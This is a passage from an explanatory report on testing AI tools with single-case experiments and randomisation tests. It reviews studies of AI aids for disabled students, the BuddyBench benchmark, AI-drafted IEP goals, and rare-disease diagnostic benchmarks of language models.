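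Withdrawal does not work for a skill that the pupil cannot unlearn. If a school tested an AI tutor that teaches children to sound out unfamiliar words, the pupils would keep the skill after the tutor was taken away. Their scores would stay high in the second A phase, and the tutor would look less useful than it was. A *multiple baseline design* is better here. Three pupils all begin sessions without the tutor in the same week. One starts using it after six sessions, another after nine and the third after twelve. If each pupil improves only after his or her own start, the tutor is the likely cause. If something else raises everyone's scores at once, such as a new timetable, the school can tell because the pupils still waiting for the tutor improve too. In a variant called a *multiple probe design*, waiting pupils take the test only at planned points, which spares them some of the testing.

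In an *alternating treatments design*, the condition changes quickly, often from one session to the next. Mara might use the aid in four of eight sessions, chosen by lottery. This design gives an answer sooner than one with long phases, and it can compare two versions of an aid as well as an aid with no aid. It does not suit the word-reading tutor, because what a pupil learned on Monday would raise her score on Tuesday.

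The minimum sizes below come from the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education and sets a higher and a lower standard for each design.

| Design | Suits | Minimum for the higher rating | Minimum for the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal (ABAB) | Help that stops when the tool is off | One pupil; 6, 5, 5 and 5 sessions | One pupil; 3 sessions in each of 4 phases |
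| Multiple baseline | Skills that stay learned | Three starting times; 6 sessions before and 5 after | Three starting times; 3 sessions before and 3 after |
| Alternating treatments | Quick effects that fade quickly | 5 sessions per condition | 4 sessions per condition |

### Reading one pupil's results

Suppose the lottery gives Mara the following order, and she gets these scores:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
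|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Right answers out of 20 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Researchers traditionally plot such scores and judge them by eye, a method called *visual analysis*. They compare the *level* of the scores in each condition, their *trend* over time, and the *overlap* between conditions. Mara averages 13.75 with the aid and 10.75 without it, a difference of 3 answers. Her scores without the aid also rise, from 9 in the first session to 13 in the seventh, so she may be getting better at the test itself. If she had done four sessions without the aid and then four with it, this trend would have made the aid look better than it was. The conditions overlap slightly, because her best score without the aid is higher than her worst score with it.

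Researchers have several measures of overlap. The *nonoverlap of all pairs*, or NAP, compares every score from one condition with every score from the other:

$$\text{NAP} = \frac{(\text{pairs in which the aided score is higher}) + 0.5 \times (\text{ties})}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Mara's four aided and four unaided scores make $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs. Her aided scores of 14, 15 and 14 are each higher than all four unaided scores, and the 12 is higher than three of them, so NAP is 15/16, or 0.94. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither condition tends to give higher scores. NAP is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap. If every aided score is higher than every unaided one, NAP is 1.0 whether the two sets are one answer apart or ten, so the evaluator should also report the difference in answers. If the sessions are independent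 and the scores roughly normal, the 95% interval for Mara's difference of 3 answers runs from about 0.4 to 5.6.

### The randomisation test

The lottery allows a test that needs neither of those assumptions. Suppose the aid made no difference in any session. Mara would then have got the same eight scores in any order of conditions, and only the labels "yes" and "no" would have fallen differently. There are

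$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

ways to choose four sessions out of eight, and the lottery was equally likely to pick any of them. The evaluator works out the difference between the conditions for all 70 and counts how many are at least as large as the real one.

Mara's four aided scores add up to 55. Only one other choice of four sessions has a total at least that high, with scores of 13, 14, 14 and 15 adding up to 56. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. If the evaluator also counts differences of that size in the other direction, because the aid might do harm, the p-value doubles to 0.057. With eight sessions, the one-sided p-value can't be smaller than 1/70, or about 0.014, even if every aided score is above every unaided one. Three sessions per condition allow only 20 orders and a smallest p-value of 0.05, while five per condition allow 252 orders and a smallest p-value of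 0.004.

The p-value must reflect the lottery the evaluator actually ran. If she grouped the sessions into four pairs and drew one aided session from each, there are only 16 possible orders, and the smallest p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. If she allowed no more than two sessions in a row under the same condition, there are 34 orders, and Mara's p-value would be 2/34, or 0.059. That restriction helps because an unrestricted lottery can put all the aided sessions last, where any practice effect would favour the aid.

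Evaluators can randomise the other designs too. In an ABAB study, they can draw the dates of the three changes at random. The 21 sessions in the table allow only one schedule, but three extra sessions allow 20 and five allow 56. In a multiple baseline study, they can randomise the order in which pupils start. Three pupils can start in only six orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.17, and a p-value below 0.05 requires at least four pupils.

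### The dispute over judging by eye

Statisticians object that visual analysis has no known error rate. Two experts can disagree about the same graph, and neither can say how often they would see an effect where there was none. The problem is worse when neighbouring sessions resemble each other (*autocorrelation*), for example if Mara reads badly all week because she has a cold.

Suppose an aid has no effect, and a pupil does five sessions without it and then five with it. If the sessions are independent, the two averages will differ by at least one standard deviation of the session scores about 11% of the time. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, this rises to about 25%, and a graph of the scores would show what looks like a step. With the same correlation, switching the condition every session would cut the chance to about 1%, because a good or bad week would then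 affect both aided and unaided sessions.

Defenders of visual analysis reply that the designs require at least three changes so that nobody judges from a single one. This only partly answers the objection. If the aid does nothing and the four phase averages of an ABAB study are in random order, they will rise, fall and rise again in 5 of the 24 possible orders, or 21% of the time. So the changes also need to be large. Defenders also argue that an experienced analyst notices things that a single number leaves out, such as a delayed improvement or a trend that began before the aid arrived. That is a good reason to plot the data, but it doesn't show how often such judgements are wrong.

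*Masked visual analysis* helps settle the dispute. An analyst who does not know when Mara used the aid looks at her eight scores and picks the four that seem to come from aided sessions. The analyst still judges by eye, but the error rate is known because the aided sessions were chosen at random. A pure guess would be right one time in 70, so a correct choice on the first attempt has a p-value of 1/70.

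Reviewers at the What Works Clearinghouse used to rely on visual analysis to decide whether a single-case study showed a positive effect, a negative effect or none. The clearinghouse's current procedures base these ratings on effect sizes and their statistical significance. *A Priori Justification for Effect Measures in Single-Case Experimental Design* argues for choosing and justifying the effect measure in advance, which stops researchers from trying several and reporting the most flattering one.

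### What can go wrong

A randomisation test remains valid when sessions are correlated, because it relies only on the random assignment. Model-based analyses are more fragile. Daza describes a study in which he and his colleagues tested on themselves whether a short night raises blood sugar. Each of the eight periods had one night of either normal sleep or at most four hours, followed by two recovery nights. A sensor took about 103 readings a day. The planned analysis found a small increase, with a p-value of 0.023. After the researchers adjusted their model, other factors explained most of the variation and the p-value was 0.66. Only one participant had enough data to analyse, and despite thousands of sensor readings, that person had been through just eight periods. Similarly, logging every click in an AI tool does not increase the number of periods a person has been through.

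*Carry-over* means that the effect of one session lasts into the next. Daza models it with an equation that, in simpler symbols, is:

$$Y_t = a + b\,x_t + c\,x_{t-1} + d\,x_t\,x_{t-1} + e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the person got the treatment in the current period and 0 if not, and $x_{t-1}$ is the same for the previous period. The usual score without treatment is $a$, and $e_t$ is random variation. Suppose the aid adds 3 answers when Mara uses it ($b = 3$) and 1 answer in the next session, because she remembers some of the words ($c = 1$). If a lottery picks the condition each time with equal chances, the estimated effect is 3, but using the aid every day would give her 4 more answers than never using it. Suppose also that the aid adds 2 fewer answers when she used it the day before, perhaps because she is bored with it ($d = -2$). The estimated effect drops to $3 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 2$.

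A gap between sessions, called a *washout*, reduces carry-over if the evaluator knows roughly how long the effect lasts. A study that alternates several interventions fails the clearinghouse's standards if a clearinghouse reviewer and a subject expert agree that carry-over is likely. Researchers cannot settle that question from their own data. Some tools take several sessions to start helping, and the evaluator can leave those sessions out of the comparison if she decides how many to drop before seeing the scores.

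Practice improves scores whether or not the tool works. Using new passages in every session reduces this effect, and randomizing the order of the conditions spreads what remains over both.

Mara will know when she has the aid, and she may try harder because it is new. The person marking her answers should be *blind* to which sessions were aided. A control version of the tool also helps. Daza describes a study of eight adults with severe intellectual disabilities in which a computer played a few seconds of a favourite video whenever a webcam detected a response. In a control phase, the video played throughout the session whatever the person did. Participants responded more often when the video depended on their responses, so the video alone did not explain the improvement. Mara's control could be the same tablet and passages with the AI switched off.

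A newer threat is that the company behind the aid may update its AI model during the study without telling the school. In an ABAB study, an update between the two B phases would mean that they test different products. In an alternating design, the randomisation test would still be valid, but the average effect would describe a mixture of two tools, one of which no longer exists. The evaluator should ask the supplier to fix the version for the length of the study, and save every output. She should also run the same few passages through the aid each day to detect unannounced updates. If the version does change, she should analyse the sessions before and after the change separately.

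### The current standards

The clearinghouse's current rules are in version 5.0 of its handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022). A single-case study must report the score for every session, not just averages, and the researcher must control when the conditions change. The study needs at least three opportunities to show the effect, at three different times. When the outcome is an observer's record of behaviour, a second observer must independently score at least 20% of the sessions and agree with the first at least 80% of the time, or with a kappa of at least 0.60. A study with a different teacher in every aided phase would fail because the teacher would be a confounding factor.

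Version 5.0 also checks statistically for baselines that were improving before the tool arrived. Reviewers calculate NAP between the last three baseline sessions and all the earlier ones, and a value above 0.85 lowers the study's rating. The clearinghouse calls this cutoff "relatively arbitrary and novel" and intends it to catch only egregious cases, but it also fails some baselines that have no trend. In a six-session baseline with no trend, 2 of the 20 ways the scores can divide between the first three sessions and the last three exceed the limit, so one such baseline in ten fails by chance. In a multiple baseline study of three pupils, with trendless baselines of 6, 9 and 12 sessions, the chance that at least one fails is about 19%, and a single failure lowers the rating of the whole study.

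Special-education researchers have objected to the minimum numbers of sessions. The CEC Division for Research (2021), part of the Council for Exceptional Children, argued that two of the single-case rules in version 4.0 were making it harder to produce good research. Long baselines also make pupils wait for help while they repeat a test they can't do. Version 5.0 nevertheless raised the minimum for the first baseline from five sessions to six. It partly met the objection by allowing three sessions if all the scores are identical, as they are for a pupil who gets zero every time.

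The clearinghouse's role may shrink. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Education received a report recommending that the clearinghouse produce only practice guides and tools.

The main guideline for reporting a single-case study is SCRIBE, the Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions, a checklist of 26 items. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists the 2016 version. Medical n-of-1 trials have their own extension of CONSORT, the standard for reporting randomised trials. A study of an AI tool should also report the model's version, its instructions and settings, and any sessions in which it failed.

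### Combining several people

Mara's result becomes evidence about other pupils only when researchers repeat the study with them. A multiple baseline design includes some replication from the start, but three pupils are few to generalize from. *Approaches for Estimation and Synthesis of Single-Case Studies* describes three main ways to combine results. Researchers can calculate an effect size for each person and average them, convert the results to the scale that group trials use, or fit one multilevel model to everyone's raw scores.

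A multilevel, or hierarchical, model applies shrinkage to pupils instead of groups, pulling each pupil's result toward the average effect. Suppose six pupils try the aid, and their scores change by +5, +4, +4, 0, −3 and −4 answers. The average is +1, and a report that gave only the average would recommend the aid to everyone, including the two pupils it seems to harm. If each result has a standard error of about 1.1, like Mara's, most of the differences between pupils are real. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects, about 3.8 answers, is a more important finding than the average.

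With results this precise, the model barely changes the individual estimates, and the worst moves from −4 to −3.6. If each pupil had done fewer sessions and the standard errors were 3 points, that estimate would move to about −1, and the harm would be much harder to see. Daza recommends more flexible models that better preserve individual differences, and mentions an index of how much information is lost by describing everyone with one common pattern. The simplest protection is to publish each person's graph alongside the average.

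Single-case studies can earn an official evidence rating when they are combined. The clearinghouse normally requires at least 350 people for its two highest ratings, but a report that combines several studies of one product can earn the second-highest with as few as 20 people at more than one site. Most of the evidence must come from studies that meet the higher standard, and the combined effect must be positive and statistically significant. Results from some single-case designs cannot count towards the rating, because it requires an effect size and the clearinghouse has no procedure for calculating one for those designs.

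### Micro-randomised trials

A *micro-randomised trial* also uses repeated random assignment, but to estimate an average effect across people. Each time a participant reaches a decision point, such as opening an app, software randomly picks which option they get. The analysis then estimates each option's immediate effect, averaged over participants and occasions.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 25 doctoral students of psychotherapy over five weeks. The students practised by talking to patients simulated by a language model. After each conversation, the software picked one of four review activities with equal probability. The student reflected on either the whole session or particular things they had said, with or without AI feedback. Students did this a median of 7 times (range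 1 to 14).

After a review, students rated how much they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 4.61 when students reflected on the whole session without AI feedback. They were 1.29 points higher (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29) when students reflected on particular remarks with AI feedback. Neither AI feedback nor reflecting on particular remarks made a clear difference on its own.

Several features of the study weaken this result. A software fault affected 48% of the occasions when students were due to reflect on the whole session, including those in the comparison condition, so some students never saw the questions. The main analysis excluded these occasions. Including them reduced the gain from 1.29 to 1.00, which was still statistically significant. Students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 practice sessions, and those who found a review useless may have been less likely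 to rate it. The analysis also counted every session, so students who practised often had more influence on the average.

The ratings did not match what students did next. According to an automatic classifier, they used strong questions less in the conversation after the best-rated activity. Measuring only perceived learning would not have revealed this. Louie and colleagues suggest that the students were trying out other techniques that the classifier did not measure. The drop could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared three activities with the baseline on each of four skills, and twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Or the activity may have felt more useful than it was.

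The trial shows how a class of 25 can provide enough data to compare versions of an AI tool, with no washout and no fixed timetable. It cannot show which version suits a particular student, because someone who practised seven times got each of the four activities fewer than twice on average. If the trial had compared only two activities, with five sessions of each in random order, each student's results could have been analysed as a separate experiment, with a smallest possible p-value of 1/252.

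## How have AI tools been tested with disabled students?

Researchers have tested AI tools with disabled students mostly in small studies, nearly all of which report gains. A common weakness is that the students who used the AI also got extra teaching, more structure or more time, any of which could explain the gains.

### Single-case experiments with ChatGPT

Hoff, Grünke and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills*, worked with six ninth-graders in Germany whose learning disabilities affected their writing. They used a withdrawal (ABAB) design with five sessions in each phase and one follow-up session. In the phases without AI, the pupils did a short mindfulness exercise and then wrote a text with no help. In the phases with AI, they planned and drafted a text, then put ready-made questions to ChatGPT, for example whether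 their ideas came in a good order. They picked up to three of its suggestions and revised the text. The researchers counted the words, and three trained raters scored the quality on six criteria, with a maximum of 30 points. The averages over the six pupils were:

| Phase | ChatGPT | Words per text | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline | no | 38 | 4.7 |
| First ChatGPT phase | yes | 100 | 18.0 |
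| Second baseline | no | 75 | 13.5 |
| Second ChatGPT phase | yes | 150 | 22.5 |
| Follow-up, one session | no | 140 | 19.0 |

All six pupils wrote longer texts in the second ChatGPT phase than in the first baseline, with no overlap in length between the two phases for any pupil, so nonoverlap of all pairs (NAP) was 1.0 for each. One boy's average rose from 35 words to 141, even though he rated his enjoyment of the training 0 out of 3.

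Something in the ChatGPT phases clearly helped the pupils, but ChatGPT may not have been the cause. Those phases also added planning, worksheets and a round of revision, and Hoff and colleagues cite strong evidence that structured writing lessons help such pupils without any AI. The word counts also included whatever the pupils added while revising. When one pupil argued for abolishing homework, ChatGPT advised adding an example or a consequence, and following such advice makes a text longer. A better baseline would have included the same planning, worksheets and revision, but with a printed checklist instead of ChatGPT's suggestions.

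It is also unclear how much the pupils learned. They wrote 75 words on average in the second baseline and 140 in the follow-up, although they had no AI either time. They may have learned the routine, or the follow-up task, which apparently kept the format of the ChatGPT phases, may have led them to write more. One session is not enough to tell which. Each pupil's average quality score in the first baseline was between 4.2 and 5.6, but six ratings from 1 to 5 add up to at least 6, and the article does not explain the difference.

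Alsamani and Alsamiri (2026), in *The effects of AI-based visual instruction on the reading comprehension of students*, used a better outcome measure, a quiz on a paragraph the pupil had not seen before. Their multiple probe study included three nine-year-old boys with dyslexia at a school in Saudi Arabia. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, illustrated the events in passages from the boys' Arabic textbook. The boys' usual special-education teacher used the pictures in 30-minute one-to-one lessons, followed by a five-question quiz.

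The boys began these lessons in sessions 5, 13 and 20. Before that, they scored 0% on every quiz except one, when one boy scored 10%. Each then scored at least 80% in three sessions in a row, and stayed at that level between 3 and 13 sessions after the lessons ended, with no pictures or teaching. The boys who were still waiting to start did not improve, so the passing of time and practice at the quizzes are unlikely to explain the gains.

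But the baseline included no teaching, so half an hour alone with a specialist teacher could have produced the gains even if the pictures had come from the textbook. The boys also heard the baseline questions aloud and answered later ones in writing. Some reported scores, such as 30%, 50% and 90%, are impossible on a single quiz of five questions marked right or wrong. The study would need a phase with the same lessons and no AI pictures to show what the pictures added.

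*Single-Case Analysis of AI's Role in Action Plan Development for College Students*, a conference abstract, describes an ABAB study in which college students with intellectual disability used generative AI to turn their personal goals into action plans. The plans improved as soon as the AI was available. Plan quality is the right outcome to measure if the students will keep the tool, but it doesn't show whether they became better at planning.

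### Group studies and their reviews

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities* (2025) is a systematic review of experiments published between 2022 and mid-2025. It found 11 articles about 10 experiments. All reported positive results, but the reviewers rated none as having a low risk of bias. They rated the risk as moderate for seven, high for three and serious for one. These ratings total 11, although the reviewers calculated their percentages out of ten. The most common faults were missing or poor randomisation, raters or pupils who knew which pupils had used the AI, and the lack of a control group.

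The review's count of 3,033 participants greatly overstates the evidence. Its tables show that 1,237 were people from Italian universities who answered a questionnaire about dyslexia, and another 760 were Swedish pupils in an arithmetic study who did not have a mathematics disability. Excluding these and a few others without a learning disability leaves at most about 1,000 participants. Five of the ten experiments had 40 participants or fewer, and one of those five included only one dyslexic student.

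Some reported effects are very large. In a study of 60 dyslexic children in the United Arab Emirates, reading lessons with ChatGPT beat ordinary lessons by 1.66 standard deviations. In the Swedish study, pupils used an AI program to practise arithmetic for ten minutes per lesson over six weeks. The effect was 0.80 standard deviations for all pupils and 1.63 for those with mathematics disabilities, defined as scoring in the lowest quarter on the first test. Low scorers tend to do better on a retest anyway, so isolating the program's effect requires a comparison with equally low-scoring pupils who did not use it.

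The reviewers consider it statistically improbable that every study would succeed, and suspect that researchers or journals left failures unpublished. Even if every tool worked and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, all ten would succeed only about 11% of the time. Weak designs may also explain the uniformly positive results, since pupils measured before and after a programme usually improve a little whether or not it works.

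Other reviews are broader but report similar results. *Investigation into the Applications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Special Education* (2025) covers 15 studies from 2019 to 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Innovative Educational Technologies in Students with Learning Disabilities* (2025) covers 30 studies over ten years, most of which found significant improvements in skills such as reading and writing. *AI-based educational interventions for enhancing cognitive learning* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies of students with disabilities, reports gains of 0.82 standard deviations in regulating attention and 0.78 in storing information in memory, though pooling studies cannot remove any bias they share.

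### BuddyBench: a small trial as a benchmark

The studies so far tested a finished tool on pupils. Eo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BuddyBench*, instead tested the models that could personalise a tool for each child. The tool is an app that trains children in social communication through 153 short exercises, called drills. The benchmark uses records from two groups of children:

- **Observational cohort.** 189 children aged 6 to 18 used the app, and the analysis includes 183 of them. They include 51 with autism, 54 with social communication disorder, 50 at high risk, 24 with ADHD and 2 with intellectual disability. On average, they tried about 137 drills each.
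- **Randomised trial.** 86 children aged 10 to 18, nearly all with autism or social communication disorder, either did the six-week programme or served as controls. The boys outnumbered the girls 13 to 1, so the trial had about six girls. On average, the children tried about 50 drills each.

Four tasks use these records. The table shows the best model's result on each task beside that of a much simpler method.

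| Task | Children | Measure | Best model | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict whether a child will get a drill right | 183 | AUC, higher is better | 0.72 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| 2. Recommend the next drill | 183 | NDCG@10, higher is better | 0.43 | 0.43 (based on failure rates) |
| 3. Predict who will not improve | 83 | AUPRC, higher is better | 0.86 | 0.75 (guessing) |
| 4. Estimate the programme's effect on each child | 86 | R-loss for severity, lower is better | 0.24 | 0.25 (same effect for everyone) |

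Task 1 has the clearest result. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a drill the child got right than to one the child got wrong. The 36 models had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.72, so the better ones had learned something about the children. Many models were also 79% accurate, but only because they predicted a right answer nearly every time.

Task 2 tests whether a model's suggestions match the drills that came next in the child's record. NDCG@10 gives more credit when those drills appear near the top of the first ten suggestions. Eo and colleagues removed the dates to protect the children's privacy and inferred the order of the drills from the order of the data table's columns. A model could therefore score well by learning the usual sequence of drills, and a sequence that would help the child more might score worse. The benchmark cannot show which sequence helps more, because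 the children with detailed practice records have no clinical results from after the programme.

In Task 3, a model must identify the children who improve on none of three clinical measures, using only information from before the programme. Of the 83 children, 62 did not improve, so random guessing gives an AUPRC (a measure of how well the model picks out these children) of about 0.75. The best model scored 0.86, only modestly better, and its AUC was 0.60. Because the 83 include children from the control group, who did not do the programme, the task covers improvement for any reason, and a good score would not show whom the programme helps.

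**Task 4** is the hardest, because nobody can observe how the same child would have fared both with and without the programme. The *R-loss* gets around this by checking each estimate against what the child's starting point leaves unexplained:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)-\big(T_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)\,\hat\tau(X_i)\Big]^2.$$

Here $Y_i$ is the child's outcome and $\hat m(X_i)$ is the outcome predicted from the child's characteristics at the start. $T_i$ is 1 for a child in the programme and 0 for a control, and $\hat e(X_i)$ is the chance of being in the programme, about one half. $\hat\tau(X_i)$ is the model's estimate of the programme's effect on that child.

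For clinicians' ratings of severity, the best model had an R-loss of 0.24. Assuming the same effect for every child gave 0.25, and so did assuming no effect. On a questionnaire about social difficulties, the lowest loss was 181.4, and assuming no effect gave 181.5. Several of the more elaborate models did worse than these assumptions. Eo and colleagues conclude that they cannot reliably separate any model from the simple ones with this trial, and call the task a methodological stress test.

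This is to be expected. If the programme improved an outcome by half a standard deviation for every child, which would be a substantial effect, a model that correctly predicted this would have an R-loss only about 6% lower than a model that predicted no effect. In the trial, the R-loss for severity varied by about 24% from one part of the data to another, so chance could easily hide the difference.

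With 86 children in two groups, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the children are split into equal halves, such as younger and older, the effects on the two halves must differ by about 1.2 standard deviations for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 500 children. A trial of 86 children can therefore detect a large average benefit, but it cannot rank models by how well they predict which child will benefit.

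The paper's diagram and text also differ on whether the programme group had 45 children and the control group 41, or the reverse. Outsiders need approval from two ethics boards to check the records, but Eo and colleagues have released a simulated version for developing methods.

### AI-drafted education plans

US public schools must write an *individualised education programme* (IEP) for each student in special education, setting out the student's goals for the year and the services to help reach them. According to *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025), a survey that included 275 special-education teachers found that 57% had used AI to help with these or similar plans in 2024–25, up from 39% a year earlier, and that 15% had used it to write whole plans.

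Most tests have examined only the goals in individualized education programs (IEPs). Rakap and Balikci (2024), in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, randomly assigned 30 special-education teachers to write goals with or without ChatGPT. Both groups got written advice on good goals, and the ChatGPT group also got a handout on using the tool. On a standard 0-to-10 rating scale, the 15 teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10 and the 15 without it scored between 5.5 and 9.2, according to Government Technology's *AI for IEPs*. The ChatGPT group's scores were so close to the maximum that they leave little room to distinguish good goals from excellent ones.

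Teachers with ChatGPT also wrote a larger share of goals about communication, social skills, movement and self-care, while the other teachers wrote more about behaviour and early academic skills. This difference may matter more to a child than how the goals are worded, but the ratings do not show which mix suited the children better.

In *Chatting With GPT*, Rakap ran an experiment with 22 novice teachers. The goals written with ChatGPT got better ratings and took less time to write, according to *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026).

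Blad describes a study by Olivia Coleman and Danielle Waterfield that found no statistical difference in how experienced special educators rated goals written with and without ChatGPT. According to Edutopia, each teacher read a description of a student, wrote one set of goals unaided, then had a chatbot draft a second set from the same description. The researchers concluded that AI can reduce the workload without lowering quality. However, finding no difference would show that the two sets were equally good only if the confidence interval around the difference was narrow. Teachers who have just written their own goals may also direct a chatbot better than teachers who start with it.

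Smaller tests add little evidence. *Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT* compared goals from six Greek teachers, only some of whom used ChatGPT. Results were less consistent for speech therapy plans, which involve similar writing. An evaluation cited in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* (2025) rated AI-written plans anywhere from "Needs Improvement" to "Meets Expectations".

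Teachers' plans are a fairly low standard for comparison, because many ordinary plans are poor. Coleman is reviewing 1,100 plans written before consumer AI tools existed, and told Blad that she can often tell which ones came from the same teacher by their repeated phrases and goals. One parent told Government Technology that her son's plan repeatedly contained another boy's name. AI could improve on such plans and still write well-worded but generic goals. Perry Zirkel, a specialist in special-education law, raises this risk in Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025).

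Researchers could test whether the drafted goals are specific to each pupil by showing raters two pupils' profiles and the goals drafted for each, without names, and asking which goals belong to which pupil. Raters who guessed would be right half the time, and would get 15 or more out of 20 matches right only about 2% of the time. Even a plan that passed this test might not help the pupil. To find out, researchers would have to follow the pupils for a year and record which goals they reached, and none of these studies reports doing that.

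### Missing outcomes and missing pupils

Pupils can get better results with a tool while learning less. The 2025 review of learning disabilities calls this risk *cognitive offloading*, in which pupils let the tool do the thinking they need to practise. It cites a study, not specific to disabled students, in which people who practised mathematics with AI solved more problems but did worse on a test of understanding. The reviewers found almost no long-term follow-up in the experiments. They recommend retesting pupils without the tool after 6, 12 and 24 months, including on new kinds of task.

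Few studies reflect an ordinary special-education classroom, where pupils often have several disabilities and classmates with quite different needs. Williams, Seehorn and colleagues, in *Challenges and Design Opportunities for AI-based Tutoring and Assessment Software*, interviewed 18 US special-education teachers who had used learning software. These programs typically move pupils on once they master a topic, but the teachers said the criteria for mastery did not fit their pupils' individual plans. One teacher described a psychological test that could not give an accurate IQ score for pupils who do not speak. If a tutoring program has the same problem, its own record of a pupil's progress is a poor measure of whether it works. An evaluator could instead measure progress against the goals in each pupil's plan, using a single-case design.

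Some groups are almost absent from the evidence. Six of the 11 articles in the 2025 review concern dyslexia, and the reviewers left out studies mainly about autism or intellectual disability. BuddyBench covers autism, but its observational cohort includes only two children with intellectual disability. None of the experiments described above focuses on pupils who are blind, deaf or deaf-blind, or have physical disabilities.

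The 2025 review includes a study of an AI communication aid that helps users choose pictograms to express themselves. Such aids are mainly for people who speak little or not at all, but the study's data came from 20 students with dyslexia. Most people with dyslexia can speak, so the result is weak evidence of whether the aid would help a pupil who cannot.

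## How are diagnostic systems tested on diseases that few people have?

Most rare diseases have too few recorded patients for a separate test, and single-case experiments do not suit diagnosis. Evaluators therefore collect cases of hundreds of rare diseases, sometimes only one case of each, give a diagnostic system each patient's symptoms, and compute one score for the whole collection.

The usual score is *recall@k*, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the system's first $k$ suggestions. If $r_i$ is the position of the correct diagnosis in the system's list for case $i$, then

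$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i \le k].$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the correct diagnosis is among the first $k$ suggestions and 0 if it is further down or missing. Recall@1 counts only the top suggestion, while recall@5 suits a tool that offers a doctor a short list. Increasing $k$ never lowers the score, so comparing one system's recall@5 with another's recall@1 makes no sense.

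### A test on 5,213 published cases

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on records of 5,213 patients, drawn from 726 medical publications and covering 378 genetic diseases. Curators had described each patient's symptoms and test findings with about 16 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormalities. Software turned each record into a short prompt for a ranked list of diagnoses. The study ran the same records through Exomiser, an established program that compares a patient's symptoms with stored disease profiles. Exomiser can also use genetic data, but in this test it had only the symptoms.

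Marking a diagnostic system's answers is difficult because a disease can have several names and the system may name a family of diseases instead of the exact subtype. In an earlier study of published case reports, two human markers agreed on only 66% of their scores. Reese and colleagues used Mondo, a disease ontology that links synonyms and arranges diseases into families. They counted a suggestion as correct if it matched the patient's diagnosis, a synonym of it or a closely related broader term. For example, they accepted "geleophysic dysplasia" for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2, since a system without genetic data cannot be expected to name the subtype.

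The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. It placed the correct disease in its top ten in 36.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for Exomiser. The three models specialised for medicine did worse than all the general models.

Exomiser was built to read this vocabulary, while a language model can also read a doctor's full notes, so the comparison somewhat favours Exomiser. Several of Exomiser's developers also co-wrote the paper. The language models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

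### What the pool measures

A pooled score is a weighted average of the scores for single diseases:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \sum_d w_d R_d,$$

where $R_d$ is the system's recall@k for disease $d$ and $w_d$ is that disease's share of the cases. The pool measures the left-hand side well. If all 5,213 cases were independent, the 95% interval around 23.6% would be about 1.2 points on either side. Cases of the same disease tend to succeed or fail together, so the real interval is wider. With 14 cases per disease and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 4.9, and the interval is about 2.6 points on either side. That is still narrow enough to separate o1-preview from Exomiser.

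The pooled score gives very little information about $R_d$ for any single disease. If a system is right about 3 of a disease's 14 patients, the 95% Wilson interval for that disease runs from 8% to 48%. The 378 diseases in the test are only about 6% of the 6,000 to 7,000 known rare diseases, and they include no rare infections or other non-genetic conditions. A patient group usually can't tell from the pooled score whether a system recognises its disease, even if the benchmark includes that disease.

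A system's score also depends on what share of the benchmark's patients have the rarest diseases. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 40% of patients with the less rare diseases and 5% of patients with the rarest. The same system would score 36.5% on a benchmark in which a tenth of the patients have the rarest diseases, and 22.5% on one in which half do.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Published scores vary widely. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. The pooled recall@1 was 43.3%, with a 95% interval from 35.1% to 51.6%. But $I^2$, the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences and not chance, was 99.6%. The pooled figure therefore combines results from tests that differ greatly, and it does not predict how a system will do on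 another test.

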